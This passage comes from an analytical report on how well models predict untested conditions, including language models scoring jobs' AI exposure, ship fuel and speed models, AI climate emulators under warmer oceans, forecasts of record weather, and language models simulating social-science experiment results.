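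The difference between mean exposure and the share of highly exposed jobs matters to a planner. In this scoring system, a task usually gets 1 if an AI tool alone could halve the time it takes, 0.5 if that would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. If every job in the country scored 0.5, mean exposure would be 0.5, but the share of highly exposed jobs could be zero. Northwestern University reports a separate range of 3% to 51% for occupations at high risk, depending on the model.

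The models agreed on as few as 57% of task labels, and some of that agreement would occur by chance. Suppose, for simplicity, that the only labels were yes and no, and that one rater labeled 14% of tasks yes and another 51%. If both assigned those labels at random, they would still agree on 49% of tasks.

The gaps can be even larger for single occupations. According to the Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?*, GPT-4 rated economists 10% exposed, GPT-5 just over 50% and Claude 80%. Claude also rated many managers, from chief executives to factory floor supervisors, as highly exposed, while Gemini rated them very low.

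Yin and colleagues then used each model's scores to estimate the effect of AI on employment, comparing how employment changed in more and less exposed places and jobs. In the county-level analysis, one model's scores produced a significant negative effect, and another's produced a positive effect that was not significant. The positive estimate is compatible with no effect and possibly with a small loss, so Yin's description of the results in IZA World of Labor as a reversal from predicted job losses to predicted gains is too strong. Still, a ministry that saw only one of the two analyses could easily reach a different conclusion depending on which one it saw. Estimates based on individual workers varied 2.4-fold in size.

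Other comparisons have found similar disagreement. In *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025), the share of British jobs rated as highly exposed ranged from under 0.1% to 38% across nine models given identical tasks and instructions. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) reports only moderate agreement among eight models on the level of exposure. The models' written reasons suggest that they disagreed because they interpreted the scoring guide differently, typically on whether a task needs a human or physical presence.

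A different scoring guide can produce much better agreement. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* scores how feasible it would be for AI to learn each task by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). Three newer models produced strongly correlated scores for occupations, and all three rated computing and mathematical jobs highest and construction lowest. Strongly correlated scores can still differ in level, since one model could score every job 0.3 higher than another and rank them identically. The ministry could use such scores to decide which occupations to examine first, but it would need the levels to decide how many training places to fund.

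### Scoring from evidence

A language model asked to score a job's exposure to AI without supporting material relies on what it learned in training. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, argue that public policy should not rest on such scores. In their alternative, a program searches about 34,000 news articles and 19,000 research abstracts for material relevant to a task. The model then scores the task using what the program finds and survey data on the job's working conditions. They applied the method to all 18,796 pairs of occupation and task in O*NET, using three models that anyone can download.

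The evidence made the scores far more stable. Temperature is a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a language model's answers. Without evidence, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed the label for more than 20% of the pairs, compared with fewer than 1.6% with evidence. This shows that the method gives consistent answers, but it doesn't show that they are correct.

Mouchel and colleagues therefore looked for signs that the new labels were also better. They showed five people 200 tasks on which the two methods disagreed, without saying which method produced which label. The majority preferred the evidence-based label in 70.1% of cases and the other in 24.3%. All five had co-written the study or belonged to the same research group, and agreement between them was only moderate. Language models used as automatic judges also chose the evidence-based labels more often. In the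 abstract, the figure is over 72% for both the human and the automatic judges.

Language models' preferences are weak evidence. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) describes a similar exercise in which three outside models chose between the paper's labels and an older set. The paper discloses the exercise but does not use the results as evidence, partly because the judges were models of the same generation using the same scoring guide, so they might prefer a label simply because they shared the beliefs behind it.

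The evidence-based scores also correlated better with records of what people use Claude for, by 3.5% to 9.2% depending on the model. Mouchel and colleagues treat this as a useful signal but not proof, because people may not yet use AI for tasks it could already do. Usage records also depend on the AI service they come from. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026), a companion to the study of exposure scores, examined this problem, and Northwestern University reports that the choice of service shifted estimates of AI's effect on employment by 42% to 93%.

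The method has less evidence to use for an invented job. Mouchel and colleagues found little news about many existing physical occupations, and there is none about AI in a job that does not exist. The program could still find articles about similar tasks in real jobs, but the ministry would then have to judge whether repairing a household robot is enough like repairing a washing machine for that evidence to apply.

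### What disagreement can and cannot show

Whatever the true mean exposure is, at least one of the scores 0.14 and 0.51 must be wrong by at least 0.185, half the distance between them. Disagreement between models therefore sets a minimum for the worst model's error, but not a maximum, because the true value may lie outside the range of their answers. It also doesn't show which model is worst.

The models may also use different definitions of exposure. Yin points out in IZA World of Labor that exposure could mean that AI can do some of a job's tasks, that it will raise productivity, or that the job will disappear. If one model rates a task as exposed when AI can draft a plan for it, and another only when AI can carry it out, both scores could be right by their own definitions. But a planner who receives only a score does not know which definition it is based on.

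The comparisons show that some exposure scores are wrong, or measure something other than what their users assume. They do not measure overconfidence in the strict sense, because the scores usually come without a stated confidence. A single figure such as 51% can still mislead a reader into thinking the uncertainty is small.

Agreement between models is harder to interpret because they are trained on much of the same text and can make the same mistakes. In this case they are also rating their own kind of technology, which Yin and colleagues call circular. If three models all gave the robot repairer a score of 0.4, that score could be about right, or all three could have been trained on the same optimistic articles about robots. The Financial Times suggests that a finding deserves more trust if it holds up with several models' scores, which is reasonable to the extent that the models make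 different mistakes. Averaging across models, as the public-sector study does, reduces only the errors they do not share.

### Checks against later events

The comparison with usage records is the closest thing to a test of exposure scores so far. Surprisingly, GPT-4, the oldest model Yin and colleagues compared, gave the scores closest to measured use, the Financial Times reports. Newer models gave higher scores, perhaps because they were trained on information about more recent AI systems. Those scores may match later use better, so today's records do not show that they are wrong.

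Employment data are harder to use. *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research*, from the US research organisation Equitable Growth, argues that exposure predictions cannot yet be checked against evidence. A decline in highly exposed jobs would not confirm them, because something other than AI may have caused it. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) describes this problem in its title. *Nine Raters, One Index* reports differences between more and less exposed jobs since 2022 without attributing them to AI.

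Frey and Osborne's forecast is also hard to score because they predicted what computers would be able to do, without specifying when, rather than how many people would lose their jobs. A rise in the number of restaurant servers would not refute their 94% estimate, since employers may keep people in jobs that a machine could do.

The 2017 predictions for real occupations are easier to test, because each has a direction, a probability and a date. Once the 2030 figures are available, researchers can count how many of the occupations given a 70% chance of a growing share did gain share. Employment statistics have no category for the six invented jobs, so somebody would have to decide afterwards which new job counts as a match. As a partial substitute, researchers could enter ratings for occupations that have appeared since 2017 into the old model and compare its predictions with their later growth.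 This test would include only jobs that came into existence, so it could not show how often the model predicts demand for jobs that never appear.

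## Tests against physics: ship speeds and warmer oceans

Physics gives a good idea of the right answer to some questions about unobserved conditions, although nobody can yet check a forecast for an invented job. Engineers know roughly how much fuel a ship saves by slowing down, even to a speed it has never sailed at. Climate scientists expect land to warm more than the sea if the oceans get hotter. If a model's predictions conflict with these expectations, the model is probably wrong, even if it predicts familiar cases well.

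### Ships that slow down

Sailing more slowly is one of the few ways existing ships can cut their emissions quickly. A regulator considering a speed limit needs to know how much fuel ships burn now (the level) and how much less they would burn at lower speeds (the response). Kasahara and colleagues tested how well different models estimate each.

Kasahara and colleagues matched hourly tracking data with the annual fuel use that shipping companies reported under European Union rules for 2019 to 2021. Outside verifiers check these reports, and companies had little incentive to misreport because no binding emissions rule applied to their ships at the time. After discarding cases where the tracked and reported distances disagreed, the researchers had 2,443 ship-years (one ship's record for one year) for dry bulk carriers, which transport cargoes such as coal and iron ore, and 1,036 for container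 ships. The results here are for bulk carriers unless stated otherwise.

Kasahara and colleagues' benchmark was the engineering calculation that the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN shipping regulator, uses for its emissions inventories. It assumes that the power a ship's main engine must supply rises with the cube of the ship's speed. They compared this calculation with regressions that keep the form of the engineering equation but estimate its coefficients, with machine-learning models, and with hybrids of the two. They fitted the models to data from 2019 and 2020 and tested them on data from 2021.

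| Model | Error in total fuel for 2021 | Response to speed |
|---|---|---|
| IMO engineering calculation | 6.5% too high | The benchmark |
| Engineering calculation multiplied by one fitted number | Close to zero | Same as the benchmark |
| Engineering equation with fitted coefficients and one constraint | Close to zero | Close to the benchmark |
| Engineering equation with freely fitted coefficients | Within a few percent | Much too weak |
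| Engineering calculation with a machine-learned correction | A few percent too high | Close to the benchmark |
| Machine learning with inputs based on the physics | A few percent too low | Nearly flat |
| Machine learning in the style of the OECD's former model | Within a few percent | None |

Kasahara and colleagues tested how predicted fuel use responds to speed by changing the speed of every ship at sea by the same percentage, from 20% slower to 10% faster, while keeping distances fixed. The machine-learning models predicted almost no change in fuel use. Some of those built like the OECD's predicted that ships would burn less fuel if they sped up. The OECD used a model of this type for its shipping emissions database until 2025, when it switched to the IMO's calculation.

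By the cube rule, a ship that slows by 10% needs 0.9³, or 73%, of its former main-engine power. The voyage takes 1/0.9 times as long, so the main engine burns 0.73/0.9, or 81%, as much fuel over the whole voyage. The rule therefore predicts a fuel saving of 19%, whereas a flat model predicts a saving of about zero.

That difference can reverse a policy decision. Kasahara and colleagues price fuel at $600 a tonne and carbon dioxide at $190 a tonne, so saving a tonne of fuel and the carbon dioxide it would emit is worth about $1,190. They value cargo at $100 a tonne and set the cost of delay at 0.6% of that value per day. For a ship that can carry 70,000 tonnes and burns 600 tonnes of main-engine fuel on a 20-day voyage, slowing by 10% adds 2.2 days, which cost about $93,000. The cube rule predicts a saving of 114 tonnes of fuel, worth about $136,000, for a net gain of $43,000. A flat model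 predicts no saving and therefore a net loss of $93,000.

The same reversal appeared in the full calculation for the bulk fleet. The engineering calculation and the constrained regression implied that slowing by 5% or 10% saves more than it costs. The machine-learning models and the unconstrained regression implied the opposite, although the unconstrained regression was among the most accurate at predicting total fuel. Kasahara and colleagues draw no conclusion about whether a speed limit is good policy, because they held trade, distances and the fleet fixed.

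These models predict held-back data accurately but get the effect of changing a ship's speed wrong. Their predictions of that effect came with no confidence levels, so the result does not show miscalibration. A regulator may still see an error of a few percent on held-back data and assume that the predicted effect of a speed limit is equally reliable.

### Why the models missed the effect of speed

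Extrapolation does not explain the models' nearly flat response to the real data. Some of the models were decision trees, whose predictions level off at the edge of the data, and this could have flattened the response. Kasahara and colleagues tested this by replacing the reported fuel figures with noise-free figures computed from the engineering formula and refitting the models. The tree models still departed from the formula at the edges of the speed range, but by too little to produce such a flat response.

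A hidden cause, like the season in the hotel example, could also weaken the models' response to speed. Operators know how efficient their ships are and may run the efficient ones faster. Fast ships would then burn less fuel than the formula predicts and slow ships more, so speed would seem to raise fuel use less than it does. In simulations, this effect was small when operators reacted to fuel costs as strongly as an independent study suggests they do. When they reacted about four times as strongly, some models' response to speed weakened, but in a different pattern from the one in the real data. Random errors in the assumed condition of hulls and engines did not weaken the response.

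The unconstrained regression fits the data best when fuel per mile hardly depends on speed. Kasahara and colleagues can't tell whether this weak dependence comes from how ships report their fuel or from a real departure from the formula, so the failure remains partly unexplained.

Their check for extrapolation would have given a regulator little warning. It uses the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far a case lies from the average of the training data, adjusted for how much the inputs vary and how they correlate. Kasahara and colleagues flagged any case farther out than 95% of the training cases, so the check flags about 5% of ordinary cases. For the machine-learning model with physics-based inputs, it flagged 6% of cases when every ship was slowed by 10%, and only 10% when every ship was slowed by 20%. The rates were presumably low because a slowed ship looks much like some other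 ship that was already sailing at that speed.

The check worked better when the data changed more obviously. When Kasahara and colleagues fitted models to one type of ship and applied them to the other, the check flagged at least 90% of cases for the same set of inputs, and the machine-learning models did make large errors. A high share of flagged cases is therefore a reason for caution, but a low share doesn't show that the model has learned the right response.

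### Withholding speed from the learned part

The hybrid models avoid the problem because only their engineering part determines how fuel use responds to speed. A machine-learned correction adjusts the overall level of predicted fuel use for other characteristics, such as the ship's size and age. Its inputs exclude speed and anything computed from speed, so the correction cannot change when the speed changes.

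Suppose the engineering formula predicts that a ship will use 1,000 tonnes of fuel, and the learned correction multiplies this by 0.94. The hybrid predicts 940 tonnes. If the ship slows by 10%, the formula's prediction falls to 810 tonnes. The correction doesn't use speed, so it stays at 0.94 and the hybrid predicts 761 tonnes. Both predictions fall by 19%. When Kasahara and colleagues let the correction use speed, it relearned part of the weak relationship between speed and fuel use in the data, and the hybrid's predicted fuel use changed less with speed.

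This design preserves the formula's response even if the formula is wrong. It also assumes that the correction would stay the same at the new speed, which no one can verify outside the data. Machine learning was not necessary to get good results here. The two models that came closest on both level and response were the engineering calculation multiplied by a single fitted number and the constrained regression, and neither uses machine learning.

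The benchmark is somewhat uncertain, because nobody observed the same ships making the same voyages at different speeds. The data reject the constraint under which the regression reduces to the formula. When Kasahara and colleagues added wave resistance, the effect of slowing down in that regression fell to about a third of its previous size. They also cite a study of tankers that found the cube rule holds near a ship's design speed, but the effect is weaker at the speeds ships usually sail.

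Kasahara and colleagues also tested the models against real fuel use. They fitted the models to bulk carriers, leaving out either the slowest or the fastest quarter, and then predicted the fuel use of the ships they had left out. Models that learned the effect of speed from the data did considerably better than those that took it from the formula, although models tied to the formula did well for container ships. This test compares different ships, though, whereas a speed limit changes the speed of the same ship. The true saving from a 10% slowdown could well be less than 19%, but a saving near zero is hard to reconcile with the drag of water on a hull.

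### Oceans two and four degrees warmer

A similar test of climate emulators involved a much larger change in conditions. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight AI models of the atmosphere from six research groups. The models learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. The rules limited training data to 1979–2014, although one model used a slightly different period. Each model then simulated 1979–2024 from recorded sea temperatures and sea ice, so the last ten years served as a test.

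The models did well on the familiar climate. Most matched the average conditions in ERA5 more closely than CM4, a conventional physical model from the US agency NOAA used for comparison, though CM4 had not been fitted to ERA5. They also reproduced most of the atmosphere's response to El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. Some underestimated the warming trend, which was the main weakness on past data.

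Henn and colleagues then had the groups rerun the simulations with the entire ocean surface 2 kelvin (2°C) warmer, and again with it 4 kelvin warmer. These conditions lie far outside the training data, and there are no observations to check the results against. But physical models and theory clearly predict that air over the sea should warm by about as much as the water, and air over land should warm more.

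Two of the models, NeuralGCM-HRD and DLESyM, came fairly close to this pattern. NeuralGCM-HRD is a hybrid that combines a physical solver for the movement of air with learned components, whereas DLESyM is entirely learned, so built-in physics was not essential. ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen warmed the land, but without the extra warming expected there. The other three fully compared models, ACE2.1-ERA5, cBottle-1.3 and MD-1.5, warmed the air over the sea too little and cooled the land. (The eighth was a coarser version of NeuralGCM-HRD.)

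One possible cause is how the models handled missing values. Land has no sea temperature, but many networks need a number at every point on the map. cBottle-1.3 used a constant 290 K on land, which stayed the same when the ocean warmed. The model therefore received a hotter sea next to unchanged land values, a contrast absent from its training data. DLESyM filled the land with values interpolated from the nearby sea, and these were warmed too.

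The missing values do not explain all the results. ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen also left their land values unchanged, yet they predicted warmer land, while ACE2.1-ERA5 used no filler values and predicted cooler land. Henn and colleagues conclude that other features of the models must also matter. Still, the filler values illustrate a risk in building hypothetical inputs, which is that a planner who changes one number can leave related numbers at their old values and so describe a situation that makes no sense.

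The three models that cooled the land had also fallen furthest short of the actual warming in the held-back years, 2015 to 2024. With so few models, this could be a coincidence, but it is a reason to test how well a model follows past changes as well as past averages. Henn and colleagues stress that failing such an extreme test does not make a model useless for the present climate. The rules barred the models from using carbon dioxide as an input, because its steady rise could indicate the date and help a model memorise when past events happened. An earlier version of ACE2.1-ERA5 that used carbon dioxide captured the historical warming trend.

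Subel and Zanna (2026), in *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response*, ran a milder test and found less severe failures. They trained ocean emulators on a physical model's simulation of the pre-industrial climate, then gave them surface conditions from a simulation of the climate 6,000 years ago, when the Earth's orbit was slightly different. The seasons changed, but almost all temperatures and salinities stayed within the range of the training data. Since the physical model had simulated this climate too, Subel and Zanna knew what the emulators should predict.

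The emulators reproduced the broad pattern of change in the upper ocean but underestimated its size, and they missed slow changes in the deep ocean. Subel and Zanna also compared an emulator at different stages of training. Versions with a better score on the usual error measure for the training climate did not always predict the response to the new climate more accurately. As with the ships, a developer who chose a model by its error on familiar conditions could pick one that predicts the response to new conditions less accurately.

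### Disagreement between climate models

A planner who consulted several AI climate models would have had some warning, because the models disagreed more about land temperature when the ocean was warmer. Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles*, found that the variance between the average results of five of the models was 0.73 K² for the training period and 1.42 K² with the ocean 2 K warmer. This means the typical difference from the group's average rose from about 0.85 to 1.2 K.

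This was only a partial warning. The uncertainty range for the higher figure, 0.78 to 1.70 K², slightly overlaps the range for the training period, 0.64 to 0.82 K². The main analysis also left out cBottle and MD-1.5, two of the three models that cooled the land, because they already behaved oddly in the historical runs. Landsberg and colleagues subtracted each model's average over time before comparing them, which may have removed some of the differences in how much the land warms.

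With the warmer ocean, the variance among the AI models was 1.42 K², lower than the 2.18 K² among five conventional climate models for the past. A planner used to the conventional models could have taken this as a sign of unusually good agreement. But if the land should warm by more than 2 K, a model that cools it is wrong by more than 2 K, well above the typical disagreement of 1.2 K. A planner who had only the three models that cooled the land would have seen all of them wrongly predict cooling.

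The conventional figure is also an imperfect standard. Landsberg and colleagues found that the conventional ensemble was *overdispersed*, meaning that its range of results was too wide for the historical record, so it was underconfident about the known climate. The AI ensemble was *underdispersed*, with a range that was too narrow, so it was somewhat overconfident. Its error was smaller, partly because the AI models had learned from the same record. The comparison contains no conventional runs with a warmer ocean, so it doesn't show how the two groups would compare there.

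### The dispute over record-breaking weather

Weather forecasts can be tested against real outcomes when records are broken. Early results were unfavourable to AI. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues studied storms stronger than any in a model's training data. Subel and Zanna summarise this work as showing that AI models can reproduce extremes like those in their training data but fail to extrapolate to new ones. In 2026, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues compared AI and physics-based forecasts of record heat, cold and wind around the world. They found that the AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be.

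Two studies from October 2026 challenge how widely the second result applies. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) point out that the earlier comparisons mostly used AI models that give a single forecast. Developers usually train such models to minimise the squared error, and the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose there is a 70% chance of 36°C tomorrow and a 30% chance of 41°C, and the record is 40°C. The average is 37.5°C, so the model will not forecast a record even if it has learned the probabilities perfectly. A single run of a physical model produces one possible outcome, which will sometimes be 41°C.

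Wessel and colleagues compared two AI ensembles from Google, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with the physics-based ensemble of the European weather centre ECMWF, using temperatures over land in 2022. They counted a temperature as a record if it exceeded the highest value for that place, month and hour between 1979 and 2017. In forecasts three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 scored 24% better than the ECMWF ensemble on the probability of a record, and WeatherGen scored 21% better. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was, 39–45% of records were hotter than every member of the ECMWF ensemble, compared with 9–21% for the AI ensembles.

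The AI probabilities were also better calibrated. Records occurred about 48% more often than the ECMWF ensemble had forecast, while for WeatherNext 2 the forecast and actual frequencies differed by about 3%. On this test, the physics-based system was overconfident because its range of forecasts was too narrow. Weather services often correct such ranges statistically before issuing a forecast. A simple correction of this kind improved ECMWF's scores, but they were still worse than the AI models' scores.

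The choice of temperature data affected the result. Wessel and colleagues mainly used ECMWF's operational estimate of each day's weather, which contained about 796,000 records. ERA5 contained about 623,000, and the two sets had only about 317,000 in common. Against ERA5, the two AI ensembles lost most of their advantage, and ECMWF did better on some scores. The AI ensembles again did better against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, which are a more independent check.

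In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026), Biegert, Zhongwei Zhang (who led the earlier study) and colleagues examined how the choice of score affects the ranking of single forecasts. The physics-based model usually won when they scored only the occasions when a record occurred, as the earlier study did. That score ignores false alarms, so it rewards a model for predicting records too often. When the score penalised false alarms heavily, the AI models usually won at longer lead times.

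For every 100 heat records that occurred, ECMWF's physical model correctly forecast 53 and gave 99 false alarms. Microsoft's AI model Aurora correctly forecast 27 and gave 11 false alarms. If a missed record does a city more than about three times as much harm as a false alarm, the physical model is the better choice on these figures. Otherwise, Aurora is. Biegert and colleagues found that the models contained broadly similar information about extremes and differed mainly in how readily they forecast them.

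Results for tropical cyclones are also mixed. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted storm positions better than the ECMWF ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms scored from 2025. But FGN and the other AI model in the comparison tended to underestimate the strongest winds, while ECMWF's ensemble was closer to the reference data. An emergency planner could reasonably use the AI forecast to decide where to evacuate but still need another source to decide how strong a sea wall should be.

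The October studies weaken the claim that AI models forecast record heat worse than physical models do, but they do not settle whether AI models can extrapolate, as Wessel and colleagues acknowledge. A local record is not necessarily outside a model's training data, since a record temperature for London may be ordinary in Madrid. Some of the models Biegert and colleagues tested had also trained on data from after 2017, which could include newer records. Finally, a forecast for the next few days starts from the actual state of the atmosphere, which may already contain signs of the coming heat, while a simulation of an ocean 4 K warmer has no such starting point.

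### Storms made to order

Researchers can also use AI weather models to construct extreme events. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, started from Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic to Canada in 2022. They wanted the storm to turn west and hit the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. A program made small changes to the weather at the start of the simulation, checked whether the storm came closer to this target, and repeated this 1,000 times. The resulting storm followed a track like Sandy's but was more intense, with a central pressure of 919 hectopascals compared with Sandy's 940.

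Hakim and Agrawal suggest that such storms could be useful for emergency planning, infrastructure design and insurance, but they say the method does not show how likely the storms are. When they made 1,000 random changes of similar size to the starting weather, none produced a storm remotely like the constructed one. The model's grid was also too coarse to represent the core of a hurricane, and they do not know how this affects the results.

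Like the search that produced the six invented occupations, this method can exploit the model's errors, but the researchers present the result differently. A city could use the constructed storm to test whether its evacuation plan copes with a hurricane arriving from the east, but it would need other evidence to decide how much to spend on protection against one.

### Questions without a physical benchmark

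The main lesson from the ships does not depend on physics, so planners can apply it to social questions. A ministry whose model predicts employment accurately still has no evidence that the model correctly predicts the effect of a training programme.

A few thousand ship records and a simulation of the atmosphere are too different from a model of occupations, or from a language model, to show how often those would fail or by how much. Social questions are also harder because people may adapt to a policy (the Lucas critique), whereas the physics of drag on a ship's hull stays the same under a speed limit.

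Wrong answers are also harder to recognise in economics. Climate scientists could see that something was wrong when a model predicted that a warmer ocean would cool the land. If a model predicts that demand for household robot repairers will fall when wages rise, economists may have an opinion, but they have no law as dependable as the physics of drag to check it against. Economic theory can still help. Kasahara and colleagues cite research by the economist Isaiah Andrews and colleagues on how people choose between risky options. Flexible algorithms fitted the original data slightly better, but economic models predicted more reliably in new settings.

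The approach behind the hybrid ship model can also work without a physical law if planners have another trustworthy source for the response. Kasahara and colleagues point to a 2020 study by Fiona Burlig and colleagues of energy-saving upgrades in schools. The study used machine learning to predict how much energy each school would have used without the upgrades. Because some schools had already installed them, it could estimate their effect from differences between schools and over time.

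## Tests against real experiments: language models predicting the effects of policies

Experiments have answered some social questions, though they are a less dependable benchmark than the physics of drag. In a randomised experiment, researchers randomly choose who receives an intervention, then compare the average outcomes of those who received it and those who did not. The difference estimates the treatment effect. Other researchers can later describe the intervention to a language model as if nobody had tried it, and compare the model's prediction with the measured effect.

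There are two ways to get a prediction from a language model. One is to ask it how large the effect will be. The other is to have it answer as hundreds of simulated respondents, show the intervention to only some of them, and subtract the average answer of those who didn't see it from the average of those who did.

### Seventy survey experiments

The psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues published the most favourable large test in *Nature* in 2026. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 treatment effects. They gave GPT-4 descriptions of hypothetical respondents, along with the experiments' messages and questions, and had it estimate how these people would answer. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. *Predicting Results of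 Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 on a similar set of 476 effects.

The predicted effects were also around twice the size of the real ones, as the economist Steve Bickley points out in a commentary for The Conversation.

Both findings can be true because multiplying every prediction by the same positive number doesn't change the correlation with the real effects. Suppose the labour ministry has three letters inviting people to retrain, which would raise the share who apply by 1, 2 and 4 percentage points. If a model predicts 2, 4 and 8 points, its predictions correlate perfectly with the real effects, and the ministry would correctly choose the third letter. But suppose sending that letter to 100,000 people costs €300,000, and the ministry values each extra applicant at €50.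 The predicted benefit is €400,000 but the real benefit is €200,000, so the ministry would lose €100,000 even though it chose the best letter. Halving the predictions would correct this, but the ministry would need data from real people to know that this factor applies to its letters.

Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested the method on 15 megastudies, large experiments that compare many interventions at once. The correlations across these 606 effects were lower, but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. One possible reason is that interventions with the same goal often have similar effects, which makes them harder to rank. If a model's errors stay the same size but the true effects vary only half as much, a correlation of 0.85 falls to about 0.63. A ministry choosing between ten versions of one letter has the same difficulty.

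The survey experiments also differ from most policies. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) notes that most of the evidence for such predictions comes from online experiments that use written treatments and measure attitudes, or from correlations pooled across many studies. Someone planning a trial has to decide whether to trust one prediction about a particular intervention, population and behaviour. A training programme lasts for months, and the ministry wants to know whether people will find work, whereas the survey experiments ask people how they feel about a paragraph they have just read.

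Planners often need to know who benefits as well as how much people benefit on average. *The AI interviewer*, a paper on AI-led interviews, summarises a study in which GPT-4 repeated 154 psychology experiments. The model recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where the effect of one thing depends on another, such as a training offer that helps workers under 30 but not older ones. In the *Nature* study, GPT-4 generally performed well across demographic groups, but Bickley notes that it was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples.

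### Experiments the model may have read about

If a published result was in a model's training text, the model may repeat the result instead of predicting it. This problem, called *contamination*, makes a test too easy, so it mainly casts doubt on favourable results. Contamination is a poor explanation for a model getting an effect wrong.

In an early study, Lehr (2024) found that ChatGPT could simulate known results but had little success predicting highly novel data.

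In later studies, models did better at predicting results they could not have read. Ashokkumar and colleagues found that the correlation remained high for studies that had not been published or posted by GPT-4's training cutoff. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) gave language models the public plans that economists file before running a trial, asked them to predict the size of the effect, and scored the forecasts against results released after the models' cutoffs. The paper reports small errors across a range of interventions and settings.

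Even evidence from similar trials leaves some uncertainty. The paper reports that in earlier research, averaging the other studies of the same intervention predicted a new study's result with a median error of 0.093 standard deviations, or €930 if annual earnings have a standard deviation of €10,000. The mean error was 0.17 standard deviations, or €1,700, so some predictions must have been much further off than the median.

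These tests make simple recall an unlikely explanation for the models' success. But researchers often test new versions of familiar messages, and a model that has read about dozens of similar messages can make an informed guess even when the experiment itself is unpublished. It may have much less relevant evidence about a policy unlike any that has been tried. The trial plans also describe the intervention and the participants in detail, while a ministry considering an untried policy may have only a rough idea of either.

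Some recent comparisons do not rule out contamination. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to simulate the participants in a set of foreign-policy experiments that other researchers had published in 2022, two years before the model's release. In one, people choose a response to an epidemic after reading the options described in terms of either lives saved or lives lost, a comparison found in many psychology textbooks. The simulations matched the human result in all three experiments on individuals. When participants decided in groups, the simulated and human effects had the same direction in five of six comparisons. Random guessing would do at least that well about 11% of the time, so the group result is modest evidence. Zhu and colleagues recommend using such simulations to decide which treatments to test on people.

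### Inflated effects in newer models

GPT-4 dates from 2023, so current models might not make the same errors. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2026, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on a different set of experiments, taken from management and psychology journals. For comparison, it included a smaller open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the researchers' own model, Chiron, which they built by training Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on data about people.

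The general-purpose models correctly predicted the direction of 33 to 35 of the 42 effects, and Chiron predicted 38. The models differed more in how accurately they predicted the size of the effects. Ye and colleagues measured size with *Cohen's d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Social scientists conventionally call a d of 0.2 small and 0.8 large. On average, the three 2026 models' predictions differed from the human value of d by 1.25 to 3.9, the smaller open model's by 0.80, and Chiron's by 0.22.

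An error of this size can arise even when a model predicts both averages correctly. Suppose a letter raises people's willingness to retrain from 50 to 55 on a 100-point scale, with a standard deviation of 25. The standardized effect, d, is 5/25, or 0.2. If the simulated respondents' averages are also 50 and 55 but their standard deviation is only 5, d appears to be 5/5, or 1.0. In one of the experiments, all three 2026 models produced groups with no variation. A ministry that needs to know the rise in points could avoid this part of the error by comparing the averages instead of using d.

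Too little variation in simulated answers also leads to overconfidence. A standard significance test measures a difference relative to the variation in the answers, so nearly identical simulated respondents can make a trivial difference look certain. Ye and colleagues checked the models' test results against the human ones for 53 comparisons. Chiron correctly found no significant effect in 14, so at least 14 had no significant effect in people. The general-purpose models correctly found no significant effect in only two to five. A planner who trusted their significance tests would have believed in at least nine effects that the human experiments did not find.

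The comparison of effect sizes uses only 25 effects from eight studies, and the researchers were testing their own product, Chiron. It had an advantage because they had trained it on 63 other experiments of the same kind. Still, the results give no evidence that newer general-purpose models avoid the inflated effects found with GPT-4.

### Assistants as stand-ins for people

One possible cause is the training that turns a language model into an assistant. A *base model* has only learned to continue text. Developers then train it to follow instructions, reason step by step and give answers that users find helpful. This additional training may make it worse at imitating people who are inconsistent or mistaken.

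Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, compared base models with their further-trained versions in three open families, Qwen, Llama and Olmo. They used records of about 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in behavioural experiments, and measured how much probability each model gave to what the person actually did. The base model predicted people's responses better in almost every comparison.

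The average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. But the difference grew with each generation of Qwen, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models kept improving. So a planner who switches to the newest assistant can't assume it will simulate people better.

Reduced variation is only part of the explanation. If the extra training only raised the probability of a model's most likely answer, that answer would match people's choices as often as before, but Binz and colleagues found that it did not.

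They also tested the profiles used to simulate respondents. Adding facts such as a participant's age, nationality and education barely changed how well the models predicted that person's responses, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations. Profiles may still help predict population averages, as earlier studies found, but this result gives little support for treating one simulated reply as the answer of a particular kind of person.

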